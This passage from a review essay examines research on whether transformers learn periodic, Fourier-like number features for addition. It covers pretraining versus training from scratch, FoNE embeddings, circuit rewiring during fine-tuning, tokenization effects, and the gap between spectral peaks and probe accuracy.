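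The part of a pretrained model worth transferring depends on the new task. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), frozen embeddings from a model that had learned a + b sped up learning of 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b. For ab ± b, the useful part was a frozen transformer that had learned multiplication. Pretrained layers can therefore help in ways that embeddings do not, at least when the new task contains an operation that the layers already perform.

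The benefit of periodic embeddings also depends on how the network is trained. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) started a one-layer transformer's embeddings as waves and let training change them. Eight of 10 runs with waves reached 95% accuracy on new examples within 50,000 passes, after an average of 28,550, compared with 2 of 10 runs with ordinary random embeddings. No run with waves succeeded without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update.

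Other changes to the network had a much larger effect. When Hampton and colleagues kept the internal vectors at a fixed length and changed the readout to match, all 10 runs with random embeddings succeeded, after an average of 1,240 passes. Adding the waves reduced this average to 720. Periodic embeddings were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fast learning in their networks. GPT-2-small's failure from scratch could likewise be fixable without changing its embeddings.

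### Building the waves by hand

If a network can learn to add quickly once its numbers come as waves, developers could supply the waves themselves. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replaced learned number embeddings with a fixed formula. FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, turns every number into one token, whatever its length, and represents a number x by the pairs

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)) for T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on,

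with one pair for each digit. Decimals get additional pairs with shorter periods. To read out the answer, the method takes two coordinates of the final vector for each digit and compares them with the ten points of a period-10 circle. The closest point gives the digit.

The researchers trained networks with the Llama-3.2-1B design, in various sizes and from random weights, on numbers with three digits before the decimal point and three after it. With FoNE, a network of about 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy on addition after training on 6,400 sums. Networks with conventional embeddings needed 409,600, which is 64 times as many. There are roughly 500 billion possible pairs of such numbers, so memorization cannot explain the result. With larger training sets, the methods compared as follows:

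| Representation | Tokens for the longest number in the addition task | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 7 | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama's usual tokens | 3 | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal (one token, scaled by the number's value) | 1 | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

The xVal row shows that a single token per number is not enough if its vector only grows with the number. The choice of period matters too. Using periods 2, 5 and 10 together worked as well as using 10 alone, but with period 5 alone, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.52% because 2 and 7 fall on the same point on the circle.

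However, besides supplying waves, FoNE lines up the digits, and its readout treats each digit as a separate ten-way choice. The researchers tested how much this helps by storing the plain digits in separate coordinates, so that 567 becomes [5, 6, 7]. This version reached 99.3% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE surpassed it within 6. Much of the final accuracy therefore seems to come from separating the digits, while the waves make learning faster and remove the last errors.

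The conference version of *FoNE* reports that the 38-million-parameter network also outperforms a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Llama's pretrained layers evidently did not make up for its less convenient number format, which supports the idea that representation is the main obstacle. The result doesn't show what the fine-tuned Llama's layers contributed, because the two networks also split and read out numbers differently.

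### When the layers are pretrained too

The transplants and FoNE all use layers that start from random weights, so these networks had no earlier method of addition to reuse, but a pretrained model might. Training tends to change whatever reduces the error most easily, and if the layers already produce a rough sum, improving it is probably easier than developing a second method. The GPT-2-small experiment shows that a network can learn to add from pretrained embeddings, but not that fine-tuning a complete pretrained model works this way.

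The view is hard to defend for GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, which can already add small numbers. It is more plausible for models that start out poor at addition, which may include GPT-2-XL.

The training schedules hint that GPT-2-XL inherited more than its embeddings. GPT-2-small with transplanted embeddings was trained for 14 times as many passes over the same data as the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, at five times the learning rate. If GPT-2-XL had to build its method of addition from scratch, it did so with much less training. This is weak evidence, because larger networks often learn from fewer passes, and GPT-2-small may have reached 100% accuracy long before its training ended.

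Fine-tuning the complete pretrained GPT-2-small on the same schedule would be more informative. If it learned no faster than the version with transplanted embeddings, its pretrained layers would have contributed little. Zhou and colleagues do not report this run.

### Rewired circuits

Comparing a model's circuits before and after fine-tuning is a more direct approach. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues did this for five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Their main model was Pythia-1.4B, and they repeated the analysis on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. For addition and subtraction, Pythia's accuracy changed as follows:

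| Range of numbers | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA (rank 32) | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Up to 200 | 24.9% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Up to 400 | 12.2% | 78.2% | 75.3% |
| Up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% | 63.6% |

Their method treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other. To find out which edges matter, one could patch them one at a time, but a language model has far too many. Wang and colleagues instead estimated all the effects together:

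1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as 12 + 7, and on a corrupted one, such as 12 − 7. Record what each edge carries in both runs.
2. Create five blends between the two inputs. For each blend, calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in what the edge carries would affect the model's output.
3. Average the gradients and multiply the result by the difference between the two runs.

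In symbols,

score = | (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) · Σ ∇L(e_k) |, summed over k = 1, …, m, with m = 5,

where e is what the edge carries, e_k is its value in the k-th blend, and L measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the normal ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced the blends because a single gradient can be zero even for an important edge. This is a particular problem here. On the clean prompt, L is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero as well.

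Wang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges as the circuit. This circuit reproduced 77.5% of the pretrained model's performance on addition and subtraction, and more than 80% on the other tasks. These percentages measure how closely the circuit matches the complete model, including when the model is wrong, so a high score doesn't mean that the pretrained circuit could add well.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. Relative to the size of the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most new nodes were in the middle and later layers. Most of the edges that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed. The pattern was similar with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and changes were largest in OPT-6.7B, the biggest model. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit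 mainly by rewiring existing components. In the entity-tracking study, by contrast, the old circuit survived and fine-tuning added to it.

The location of the changes fits the idea of inherited features well. If the early layers prepare the number vectors and the middle layers combine them, fine-tuning should change the middle layers and leave the early ones as they were.

Whether the rewiring amounts to a new algorithm is much less certain. Part of the contrast between nodes and edges may come from how each is counted. If a node is in the circuit whenever any of its edges is, it can stay in while most of its edges are replaced. The 5% cutoff can also make gradual changes look sudden. Making an existing neuron more active, as LoRA did in Llama-7B, would change the scores of the edges around it and could push some of them across the cutoff, even if the model still added the same way. Since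 the change rate adds up differences between successive checkpoints, an edge that drops out and returns counts as two changes.

The scores are also estimates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the simpler version of the method, without blends, as a first-order approximation of the effect of patching.

The corrupted prompts for addition also pose a problem because they change the operator but keep the numbers, as when 12 + 7 becomes 12 − 7. An edge that only transports the last digit of 12 carries the same vector in both runs, so the difference in the formula is zero and the edge scores zero, however important it is. The method therefore selects mainly edges that respond to the operator and may leave out those that carry periodic number features. Some of the rewiring could reflect the model getting better at distinguishing plus from minus.

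Wang and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks and found that the circuit for addition and subtraction shares 51 of its 100 highest-scoring edges with the circuit for multiplication and division. Since circuits that compute different things can share about half of their strongest edges, a large overlap between the circuits before and after fine-tuning would not prove that an algorithm had survived. Testing this would require an intervention, such as cross-model activation patching of the middle layers.

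They also used the changes to guide fine-tuning, giving larger LoRA updates to the five layers whose edges had changed most than to the rest. On sums and differences up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. The selected layers also had a higher learning rate, and it is unclear whether the random ones did. If the advantage is real, the changed edges identify the layers that fine-tuning most needs to adjust, although those adjustments could still be improving an old method.

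### Pretraining with meaningless numbers

Fu and colleagues pretrained one model of about 300 million parameters on normal text and another on the same text with every number replaced by a random one. They then fine-tuned both on six-digit and nine-digit addition and tracked their progress on 5,000 test sums. The model pretrained on normal text learned much faster in both cases. A linear probe could read residues such as the last digit from that model's number embeddings but not from the other model's. Fu and colleagues suggest that such features could improve later learning.

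This is expected if fine-tuning builds on inherited features, but the two models differed in more than their embeddings. Of the 320 million parameters, 189 million are outside the embeddings, and these were also trained on different text. In the altered text, a number gave no information about the words around it or about other numbers, so attending to numbers did not improve prediction, and the layers may have learned to ignore them. Normal text contains dates in order, prices with totals and perhaps some worked sums, so layers trained on it could have learned to compare numbers, or even to add them a little. The faster learning is therefore equally compatible with the view that fine-tuning strengthens an existing computation.

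Exchanging the two models' embeddings before fine-tuning would only partly solve the problem, because each model's layers developed with its own embeddings. A cleaner test would put each set of embeddings into a new network with random layers, as in the GPT-2-small experiment, and train both networks on the same sums. Any difference in learning speed would have to come from the embeddings. Both sets have Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, so the test would also show whether the peaks help by themselves or only when the residues are readable.

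## The view that task format and training conditions decide whether periodic features appear

Periodic number features can also develop without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of about 300 million parameters from random weights on addition alone. Some developed clear features of periods 2, 5 and 10, and others did not. The main difference was whether the tokenizer split the numbers into several tokens. The GPT-2-XL experiment used one token per number, the format that did not produce these features in the models trained from scratch.

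### Nine-digit and three-digit sums

The networks used Llama 3's number tokens, which cover 0 to 999, and trained on 3 billion tokens of problems of the form a + b = c. The loss included only the tokens after the equals sign. Some networks trained on numbers of one to nine digits, which take up to three tokens each. Others trained on every sum up to 999, so both inputs and the answer were single tokens. For each task, Fu and colleagues ran two random seeds with AdamW and two with Muon, a newer optimizer that rebalances each update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

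| | Nine-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per input number | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Fourier peaks | At the expected decimal periods with both optimizers | Differ between optimizers and seeds |
| Linear probes for n mod 2, 5 and 10 | Nearly perfect | Near chance |
| Circular probe for the last digit | 84% accuracy | 11% accuracy (chance is 10%) |
| Learning | Smooth, almost perfect on new sums | Depends on optimizer and seed |

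The circular probe projects each number embedding onto a plane and checks which of ten evenly spaced directions it is closest to.

On three-digit sums, one AdamW network learned all its training examples and began to solve new ones only after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other AdamW network never learned all its training examples and stayed at chance on new ones. The Muon networks had Fourier peaks, but at frequencies that don't correspond to remainders.

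The AdamW network that eventually succeeded shows that a transformer can learn to add without organising its number embeddings by remainder. It must work out the last digit another way, perhaps in later layers. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch also solved most new sums without periodic outliers.

The two tasks differ in the number of possible problems as well as the number of tokens. There are only about 500,000 three-digit problems, and each network trained on them roughly a thousand times, so it could memorize them. The nine-digit problems number in the quintillions, which is too many to memorize.

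Fu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using the same six-digit addition problems and changing only the tokenizer. One tokenizer grouped the digits in threes, while the other gave most numbers their own token. Only the network with three-digit tokens developed the peaks and passed the probes for 2, 5 and 10.

This comparison has a different weakness, because single tokens for six-digit numbers require a vocabulary of up to a million numbers instead of a thousand. The network sees each token far less often and may not learn a good vector for it. But rare tokens can't explain the three-digit result, where each of the thousand tokens appeared very often, and a small set of problems can't explain the six-digit result. The token format is the simplest explanation for both.

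### Why splitting numbers favours remainders

A network that receives numbers in groups of three digits is in effect adding in base 1,000. Counting the groups from the right, starting at 0, each output token has to satisfy

c(i) = (a(i) + b(i) + γ(i)) mod 1000,

where the carry γ(i) is 0 or 1, and γ(0) = 0 because nothing carries into the rightmost group.

Take 347,815 + 231,392 = 579,207, with two tokens per number:

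1. The right-hand groups add up to 815 + 392 = 1,207. No token goes above 999, so the output is 207 and the carry is 1.
2. The left-hand groups and the carry add up to 347 + 231 + 1 = 579.

If the network writes the answer in the usual order, it has to know the carry before it outputs the 207.

A size estimate that varies smoothly with the inputs doesn't work well for the right-hand token. The answer to 815 + 184 is 999, but the right-hand token for 815 + 185 is 000, so adding one to an input moves the output from one end of the range to the other. The last digit simply goes from 9 to 0, as it does every ten numbers.

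The wraparound also limits which remainders are useful. The table adds the remainders of the two inputs and compares the result with the remainder of the correct output token:

| Period | 815 + 392, output 207 | 347 + 231, output 578 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 + 2 gives 7, correct | 7 + 1 gives 8, correct |
| 5 | 0 + 2 gives 2, correct | 2 + 1 gives 3, correct |
| 2 | 1 + 0 gives 1, correct | 1 + 1 gives 0, correct |
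| 3 | 2 + 2 gives 1, but 207 leaves 0 | 2 + 0 gives 2, correct |
| 7 | 3 + 0 gives 3, but 207 leaves 4 | 4 + 0 gives 4, correct |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 work in both columns because they divide 1,000, so dropping the thousand doesn't change the remainder. Periods 3 and 7 fail once the sum wraps around. The sum 347 + 231 = 578 doesn't wrap around, so every period works, including non-integer ones. Fu and colleagues point out that single-token sums look the same modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111. Nothing in the task favors decimal periods, so the optimizer and the random seed determine which periods the network learns.

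The same rule holds in any base. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) separates the rule into a sum of digits and a carry function. In ordinary addition, the carry depends on whether the sum of the lower groups reaches the base, as 815 + 392 = 1,207 does when the base is 1,000. A network adding multi-token numbers therefore needs some information about size as well as remainders.

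Fu and colleagues write that multi-token addition forces the network to solve modular subproblems. The outputs are modular results, but a network could in principle produce them without separate features for the last digit or parity, for example by calculating 1,207 exactly and subtracting 1,000. The experiments show that the networks did learn such features, though the equation alone did not guarantee that they would.

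They also suggest that the features appear in the embeddings because their networks use one matrix for both input and output, so an arrangement that helps select the right output token also becomes the arrangement of the input vectors. GPT-2-XL shares its matrix too but developed no periodic outliers when trained from scratch, so sharing alone is not enough to produce them.

The next step of their argument is weaker because it does not explain why the networks prefer some periods over others. They reason that the task increases the embeddings' total power at the harmonics of period 1,000, and that this produces power at the periods the networks prefer, such as 2, 5 and 10, which divide 1,000. But with a thousand embeddings, every nonzero frequency in the Fourier transform is a harmonic of period 1,000, so the total measures only how spread out the embeddings are. A wave that completes seven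 cycles between 0 and 1,000 fits the wraparound as well as a wave of period 10 does, although its period is about 143 and it has no particular connection with the last digit.

### Addition in bases 10, 15 and 16

Fu and colleagues base their explanation on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If two numbers share no factor greater than 1, an integer's remainders when divided by each of them determine its remainder when divided by their product. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7. A network can therefore find the last digit of a sum by solving two smaller problems, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5, and combining the results.

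To test this, they trained networks on six-digit addition in three number bases:

| Base | Factors without a common divisor | Remainders that linear probes could read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 5 | 2, 5 and 10, perfectly |
| 15 | 3 and 5 | 3, 5 and 15, perfectly |
| 16 | None, since 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | None above chance |

The base-15 result is good evidence that the task can determine which periods appear. These networks had no text from which to learn decimal features, and changing the base replaced features for 2 and 10 with features for 3 and 15. Transformers evidently have no built-in bias toward decimal periods.

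The theorem explains the base-16 result less well. Parity is as simple a subproblem in base 16 as in base 10, because the last digit still determines whether a number is even and the parity of a sum still depends only on the parities of the inputs. Yet the base-16 network did not learn parity in a form that a probe could read. The theorem describes when small remainders are enough to reconstruct a larger one, but a network might learn a small remainder even when it isn't enough. For a three-digit token, remainders modulo 2 and 5 determine only the last digit. Reconstructing the whole token takes remainders modulo 8 and 125, whose product is 1,000.

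Networks can also learn periodic features when the modulus is prime and so has no smaller factors, as in the one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Such factors may still favor some periods over others when they exist. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes the frequencies in this kind of network as sparse, random and dependent on the seed. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) accordingly selects the five strongest frequencies separately for each of six independently trained networks.

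The base-16 network could be a similar case. Fu and colleagues say in one place that its spectrum has peaks at arbitrary frequencies and in another that it has no spikes. If it has peaks, the network may use waves that a probe for small remainders can't detect. For instance, if the sixteen digits were evenly spaced in order around a circle, even and odd digits would alternate, so no straight line in that plane could separate them.

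Testing more bases would help decide this. If the theorem is the right explanation, networks should learn separable remainders in bases 12 and 14, which are products of smaller coprime numbers, but not in bases 8 and 9, which aren't.

### Splitting only the inputs or only the answer

A tokenizer normally treats inputs and answers alike, so experiments with ordinary tokenizers can't show which of the two matters. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied them separately. They trained 720 transformers from scratch on sums up to 999, each with about 3.4 million parameters, using different learning rates, amounts of weight decay and seeds. When they split a number into digits, they put the last digit first, so the network could work out each carry before it needed it. The five best checkpoints for each format had these average accuracies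 on new sums:

| Inputs | Answer | Whole answer correct | Last digit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% | 100% |
| Separate digits | One token | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| One token each | Separate digits | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% | 85.7% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that answer format matters most. A network that writes its answer digit by digit chooses among ten options at a time, and each choice gets its own error signal. If the answer is a single token, the network has to choose among a thousand numbers at once, and the loss doesn't indicate which digit was wrong. When the researchers trained all the networks with the same settings, those with the same answer format had similar learning curves.

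In the best checkpoints, however, splitting either the inputs or the answer into multiple tokens raised accuracy to almost 99% or more. This suggests that the difficult case is when the inputs and the answer are all single tokens, as they were for GPT-2-XL. The network then has to learn from the sums alone that 15, 25 and 35 have something in common, whereas with digits as inputs all three contain the same token for 5.

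In the networks with single tokens throughout, nearly every wrong answer had the wrong last digit, while the hundreds digit was correct 96.4% of the time. Like GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, these networks seem to estimate the size of a sum better than its last digit.

Baeumel and colleagues also used circular probes to look for the answer's digits in the residual stream at the equals sign. The probes failed on networks where every input number and answer was a single token, though these networks solved most of the problems. Baeumel and colleagues think these networks represented the digits in some form other than a circle. But the probes could read all three digits when the inputs were separate digits and the answer was one token. A single-token answer therefore doesn't rule out circular features if the network gets separate digits as input.

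These probes test the representation of the answer, while Fu and colleagues' probes test the number embeddings. Even so, the two studies agree that decimal circles are unlikely when every number is a single token.

### Training conditions within a digit format

Splitting numbers into digit tokens does not alone determine whether periodic features appear. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares small networks of the same design on products of two four-digit numbers, written digit by digit. A network trained only on the problems and final answers got about 1% of the products right, although it got 81% of the individual digits right. Another network was trained with worked steps that were gradually removed, and the study describes Fourier structure in that network's embeddings and internal vectors.

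The waves in that network have periods 10, 5 and 2, so addition is not the only digit-based task associated with these periods. However, the study fits the ten digits with a constant and five wave functions, and five functions would explain about 56% of the variation even if the digits were arranged randomly. The fit must therefore explain well over 56% to be good evidence of a circle. Adding the remaining waves gives a perfect fit, but it would do so for any ten points.

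Studies of digit-by-digit addition also disagree about what networks learn first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that they learn the digits from left to right, the reverse of the order in which people carry. In five-digit addition, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds that the loss falls more slowly for the higher digits because they depend on carries. The same equation describes each digit in both cases, so the format evidently does not determine the order of learning.

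### The GPT-2-XL result in this light

Zhou and colleagues trained their from-scratch network only on single-token sums, a setting in which features of periods 2, 5 and 10 do not form. Fu and colleagues' three-digit runs also did not produce these features, with a different architecture, larger numbers and a second optimizer.

They also make it less likely that GPT-2-XL simply needed more training:

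| | GPT-2-XL from scratch | Each three-digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Different sums in the data | 27,400 for training | About 500,000, including test sums |
| Passes through them | 500 | About 1,000 |
| Sums seen in total | 13.7 million | About 500 million |
| Weight updates | About 856,000 | About 5,700 |

The newer networks saw about 36 times as many sums as GPT-2-XL and still did not develop the decimal features. However, they received fewer updates, as the last row shows. GPT-2-XL was updated after every 16 problems, while the figure of 5,700 updates for the newer networks assumes that Fu and colleagues kept the batch size of about 524,000 tokens that they list for their language models. The nine-digit networks learned the features with the same token budget, so a general lack of training, such as too few updates, is not a good explanation for why the others did not.

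The newer results limit the conclusions that the GPT-2-XL comparison can support. Pretraining may be crucial for the Fourier mechanism in single-token addition, as Zhou and colleagues concluded, but the nine-digit networks learned periodic number embeddings without pretraining. Fu and colleagues describe training on general text and training on multi-token addition as two separate ways for models to learn such features.

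The two experiments don't match perfectly, because GPT-2-XL solved most new sums while one of the AdamW networks solved essentially none. The networks therefore didn't all fail to develop the features in the same way. The new embeddings also don't show that the nine-digit networks add by the method Zhou and colleagues found in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. Training GPT-2-XL from scratch on multi-token sums and then filtering out its fast waves would test both points.

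### The case for pretraining

Those who stress pretraining can accept all of these results. Single-token addition does not produce decimal features, yet the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL had and relied on them, so they must have come from pretraining. On this reading, the newer experiments strengthen the original one because they rule out the addition task as the source of the features.

The pretrained embeddings also let GPT-2-small learn the same single-token sums perfectly when its other layers were randomly initialized. Pretraining therefore supplied something useful for the task that training on the task alone did not reliably produce.

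Periodic features also seem able to form from text without the regular three-digit groups that explain the nine-digit result. GPT-2's tokenizer splits longer numbers irregularly, so its tokens don't line up in columns of base 1,000. Yet a linear probe that Fu and colleagues trained on GPT-2-XL's pretrained number embeddings recovered the last digit with a kappa of 99.4%. The model must have learned this mostly from how people use numbers in text, since its training did little to reward solving long sums modulo 1,000.

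The importance of pretraining is harder to judge when researchers fine-tune a model on multi-token sums. The pretrained model already has periodic features, but a randomly initialized network would also tend to develop them on this task, so finding them after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model reused the old ones. To show reuse, researchers would have to compare the directions of the features before and after fine-tuning, and train the same network from scratch as a control. Single-token addition avoids much of this difficulty, so it is a good setting for studying whether models reuse pretrained features, though a poor guide to whether networks can learn periodic features without text.

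## Whether a periodic spectrum shows features that a model can use

The debate about fine-tuning depends on which networks have periodic number features, and much of the evidence on this consists of peaks in Fourier spectra. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in almost everything they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single vector. The same peaks appeared without a model, when they counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of text and took the Fourier transform of the counts.

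This is probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than the numbers next to them. A number's count can therefore help distinguish 200 from 201, but it helps little in distinguishing 203 from 207. An embedding could have a single coordinate, equal to 1 for multiples of 10 and 0 for every other number. Its spectrum would have a strong peak at period 10, but the best possible classifier using it would get the last digit right only 20% of the time, a kappa of 11%.

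### What a peak guarantees

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem about the gap between peaks and probes. Sort the numbers from 0 to N−1 into T classes by their remainder on division by T, so that for T = 10 one class contains 8, 18, 28 and so on. Let μ(r) be the average vector of class r, and μ the average of all the vectors. Then define

between-class scatter = average over r of ‖μ(r) − μ‖²

within-class scatter = average over n of ‖e(n) − μ(n mod T)‖²

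Between-class scatter measures how far apart the class centres are. Within-class scatter measures how widely the numbers in a class spread around its centre. A linear probe works well when the centres are far apart and the spread around them is small.

Both quantities are related to the spectrum. Let Φ(T) be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. If T divides N, then

between-class scatter = Φ(T) / N

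within-class scatter = (power at all other nonzero frequencies) / N.

The theorem shows that if Φ(T) is zero, all the class centres coincide and a linear probe cannot beat chance. But it also shows that however large Φ(T) is, there are some embeddings with that much power on which no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance.

The first part is true of the probes that Fu and colleagues train, but not of every linear classifier. Suppose three even numbers lie at 0 on a line, and three odd numbers lie at −2, 1 and 1. Both classes average 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. The probes use logistic regression, which would not produce this threshold because its loss is lowest with every weight at zero when classes of equal size have the same average.

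Fu and colleagues summarise the theorem by calling a peak necessary but not sufficient, but the proof requires only some power at these frequencies, not a visible peak. If one coordinate were 0.001 for even numbers and −0.001 for odd ones, and the other coordinates were large and unrelated to parity, the overall spectrum would have no visible peak at period 2. A classifier that used only the small coordinate would still always be right. So the missing peaks in the GPT-2-XL trained from scratch do not rule out usable residues. The model probably lacks them, though, since linear probes were also near chance on the smaller networks that Fu and colleagues trained on single-token sums.

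### A worked example on a line

To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues use embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For T = 10, this is A times the last digit plus B times the number formed by the other digits, so 108 lies at 8A + 10B. Increasing A moves the classes apart, and increasing B stretches each class along the line.

They illustrate this with A = 5, the numbers from 0 to 999, and two values of B, 0.03 and 31. The value 50 is also instructive:

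| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of 98 | 40.27 | 319 | 490 |
| Position of 107 | 35.30 | 345 | 535 |
| Position of 108 | 40.30 | 350 | 540 |
| Position of 118 | 40.33 | 381 | 590 |
| Between-class scatter | 206 | 206 | 206 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | 801,000 | 2,083,000 |
| Power at period 10, relative to neighbouring frequencies | 2.8 million times | 2.6 times | about equal |
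| Best linear classifier for the last digit | 100% | about 11% | about 11% |

The power at period 10 is exactly the same for B = 0.03 and B = 31. With B = 0.03, the numbers form ten separate bands, one for each last digit, and nine cuts separate them. With B = 31, the ten classes are interleaved along the whole line. For example, 108 is much closer to 107 than to 98 or 118. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains all ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so the classifier cannot separate the classes.

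With B = 50, the formula simplifies to e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line with no periodic component. It still has as much power at period 10 as the ten clean bands do, because a straight line has some power at every frequency. It has no peak there, since the neighbouring frequencies are equally strong. The power at a period is therefore informative only when compared with the power at neighbouring frequencies.

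The embeddings in the proof have a great deal of power at period 10 but hardly any visible peak, which limits what the proof establishes. In this family of embeddings, the power at period T is about (AT/B)² times that of its neighbours. The proof requires B to be greater than (T−1)·A, which is 45 here, so the factor is at most 1.23. The case B = 31 better illustrates a visible peak that a linear probe cannot use, and real networks provide more striking examples.

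### Why direction matters

With one coordinate, the spectrum fully determines the scatter between classes and within them. With many coordinates, it determines only the total of each, because it sums the power over all coordinates. Even when the spectrum is identical, a probe can separate the classes if they differ along directions in which each class is compact, but the classes overlap if they differ along directions in which each is very spread out.

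Fu and colleagues therefore look for the single direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter. They show that the spectrum confines this ratio to a range:

Φ(T) / (N·(T−1)·s_max) ≤ best ratio ≤ Φ(T) / (N·s_min),

where s_max and s_min are the within-class scatter along the widest and narrowest directions. The upper limit is (T−1)·s_max/s_min times the lower one. In one of their networks s_max/s_min was 8,569, so at T = 10 the two limits differed by a factor of about 77,000.

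The embeddings in these experiments have 1,024 coordinates for only 1,000 numbers, and with that many coordinates a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. A probe's accuracy on the numbers it trained on is therefore meaningless. Fu and colleagues score their probes on held-out numbers and average the results over 30 runs.

### A transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text

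The network with the ratio of 8,569 was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates an internal memory. Fu and colleagues trained it and several other models on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The transformer and the LSTM both had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM had more power at period 10. Linear probes for the last digit gave very different results:

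| Source of the number vectors | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon optimizer | 85.4% |
| Transformer, AdamW optimizer | 72.1% |
| Mamba-2, AdamW | 80.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet, Muon | 77.8% |
| word2vec (one vector per word, no deep network) | 29.3% |
| LSTM, AdamW | about 0% |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39% |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0% |

The usual comparison is between the transformer that scored 85% and the LSTM, which scored at chance, but the two were trained with different optimizers. The transformer trained with AdamW, like the LSTM, is a fairer comparison, and its score of 72% leaves the conclusion unchanged. The LSTM also had fewer parameters outside its embeddings (101 million against 189 million), but size probably does not explain its failure, because reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

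The scatter measurements explain the result better. The LSTM's best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundredth of the transformer's, so its periodic signal lay in directions where each class was very spread out. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies, which suggests that its embeddings contained little information about a number beyond how common it was.

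Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's kappa to 39% for the last digit and 85% for parity. Fu and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it. The probes test only the embeddings, so the original LSTM might compute last digits in a later layer.

### Which properties of text produce usable features

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and optimizer fixed and changed what the model could learn from the text. In one version, they replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus. This preserved realistic sequences of numbers but separated them from the words they belonged with. In another, they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency. They also limited how much text, or how many numbers, the model could see at once:

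| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| 64 tokens visible | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| 8 tokens visible | 51.7% |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| 2 tokens visible | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random | about 0% |

The peaks were nearly the same in every condition. They persisted even when the numbers were random and the only regularity left was how often each one occurred. On their project page, Fu and colleagues conclude that a peak is evidence about the training text, but not necessarily about the model.

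A periodic spectrum alone does not give a model residues it can use. The words around a number seem to matter most. A model that saw only one number at a time, and so could learn nothing from other numbers, still did better than one that saw realistic number sequences among the wrong words. Neither the surrounding words nor the other numbers alone explain the full 85.4%, so the model evidently combines them. The conditions are not perfectly separate, because limiting how many numbers the model sees also shortens the text around them.

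Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical reason why such co-occurrence produces waves. If the chance of finding two months in the same passage depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, each row of the co-occurrence table repeats the row above, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines, so word vectors that summarise it vary in waves across the months.

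By the same reasoning, decimal waves would arise for numbers if numbers ten apart occurred together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart. This is plausible for prices, ages and lists of round figures, but Fu and colleagues' experiments do not test it directly because they remove whole categories of co-occurrence at once.

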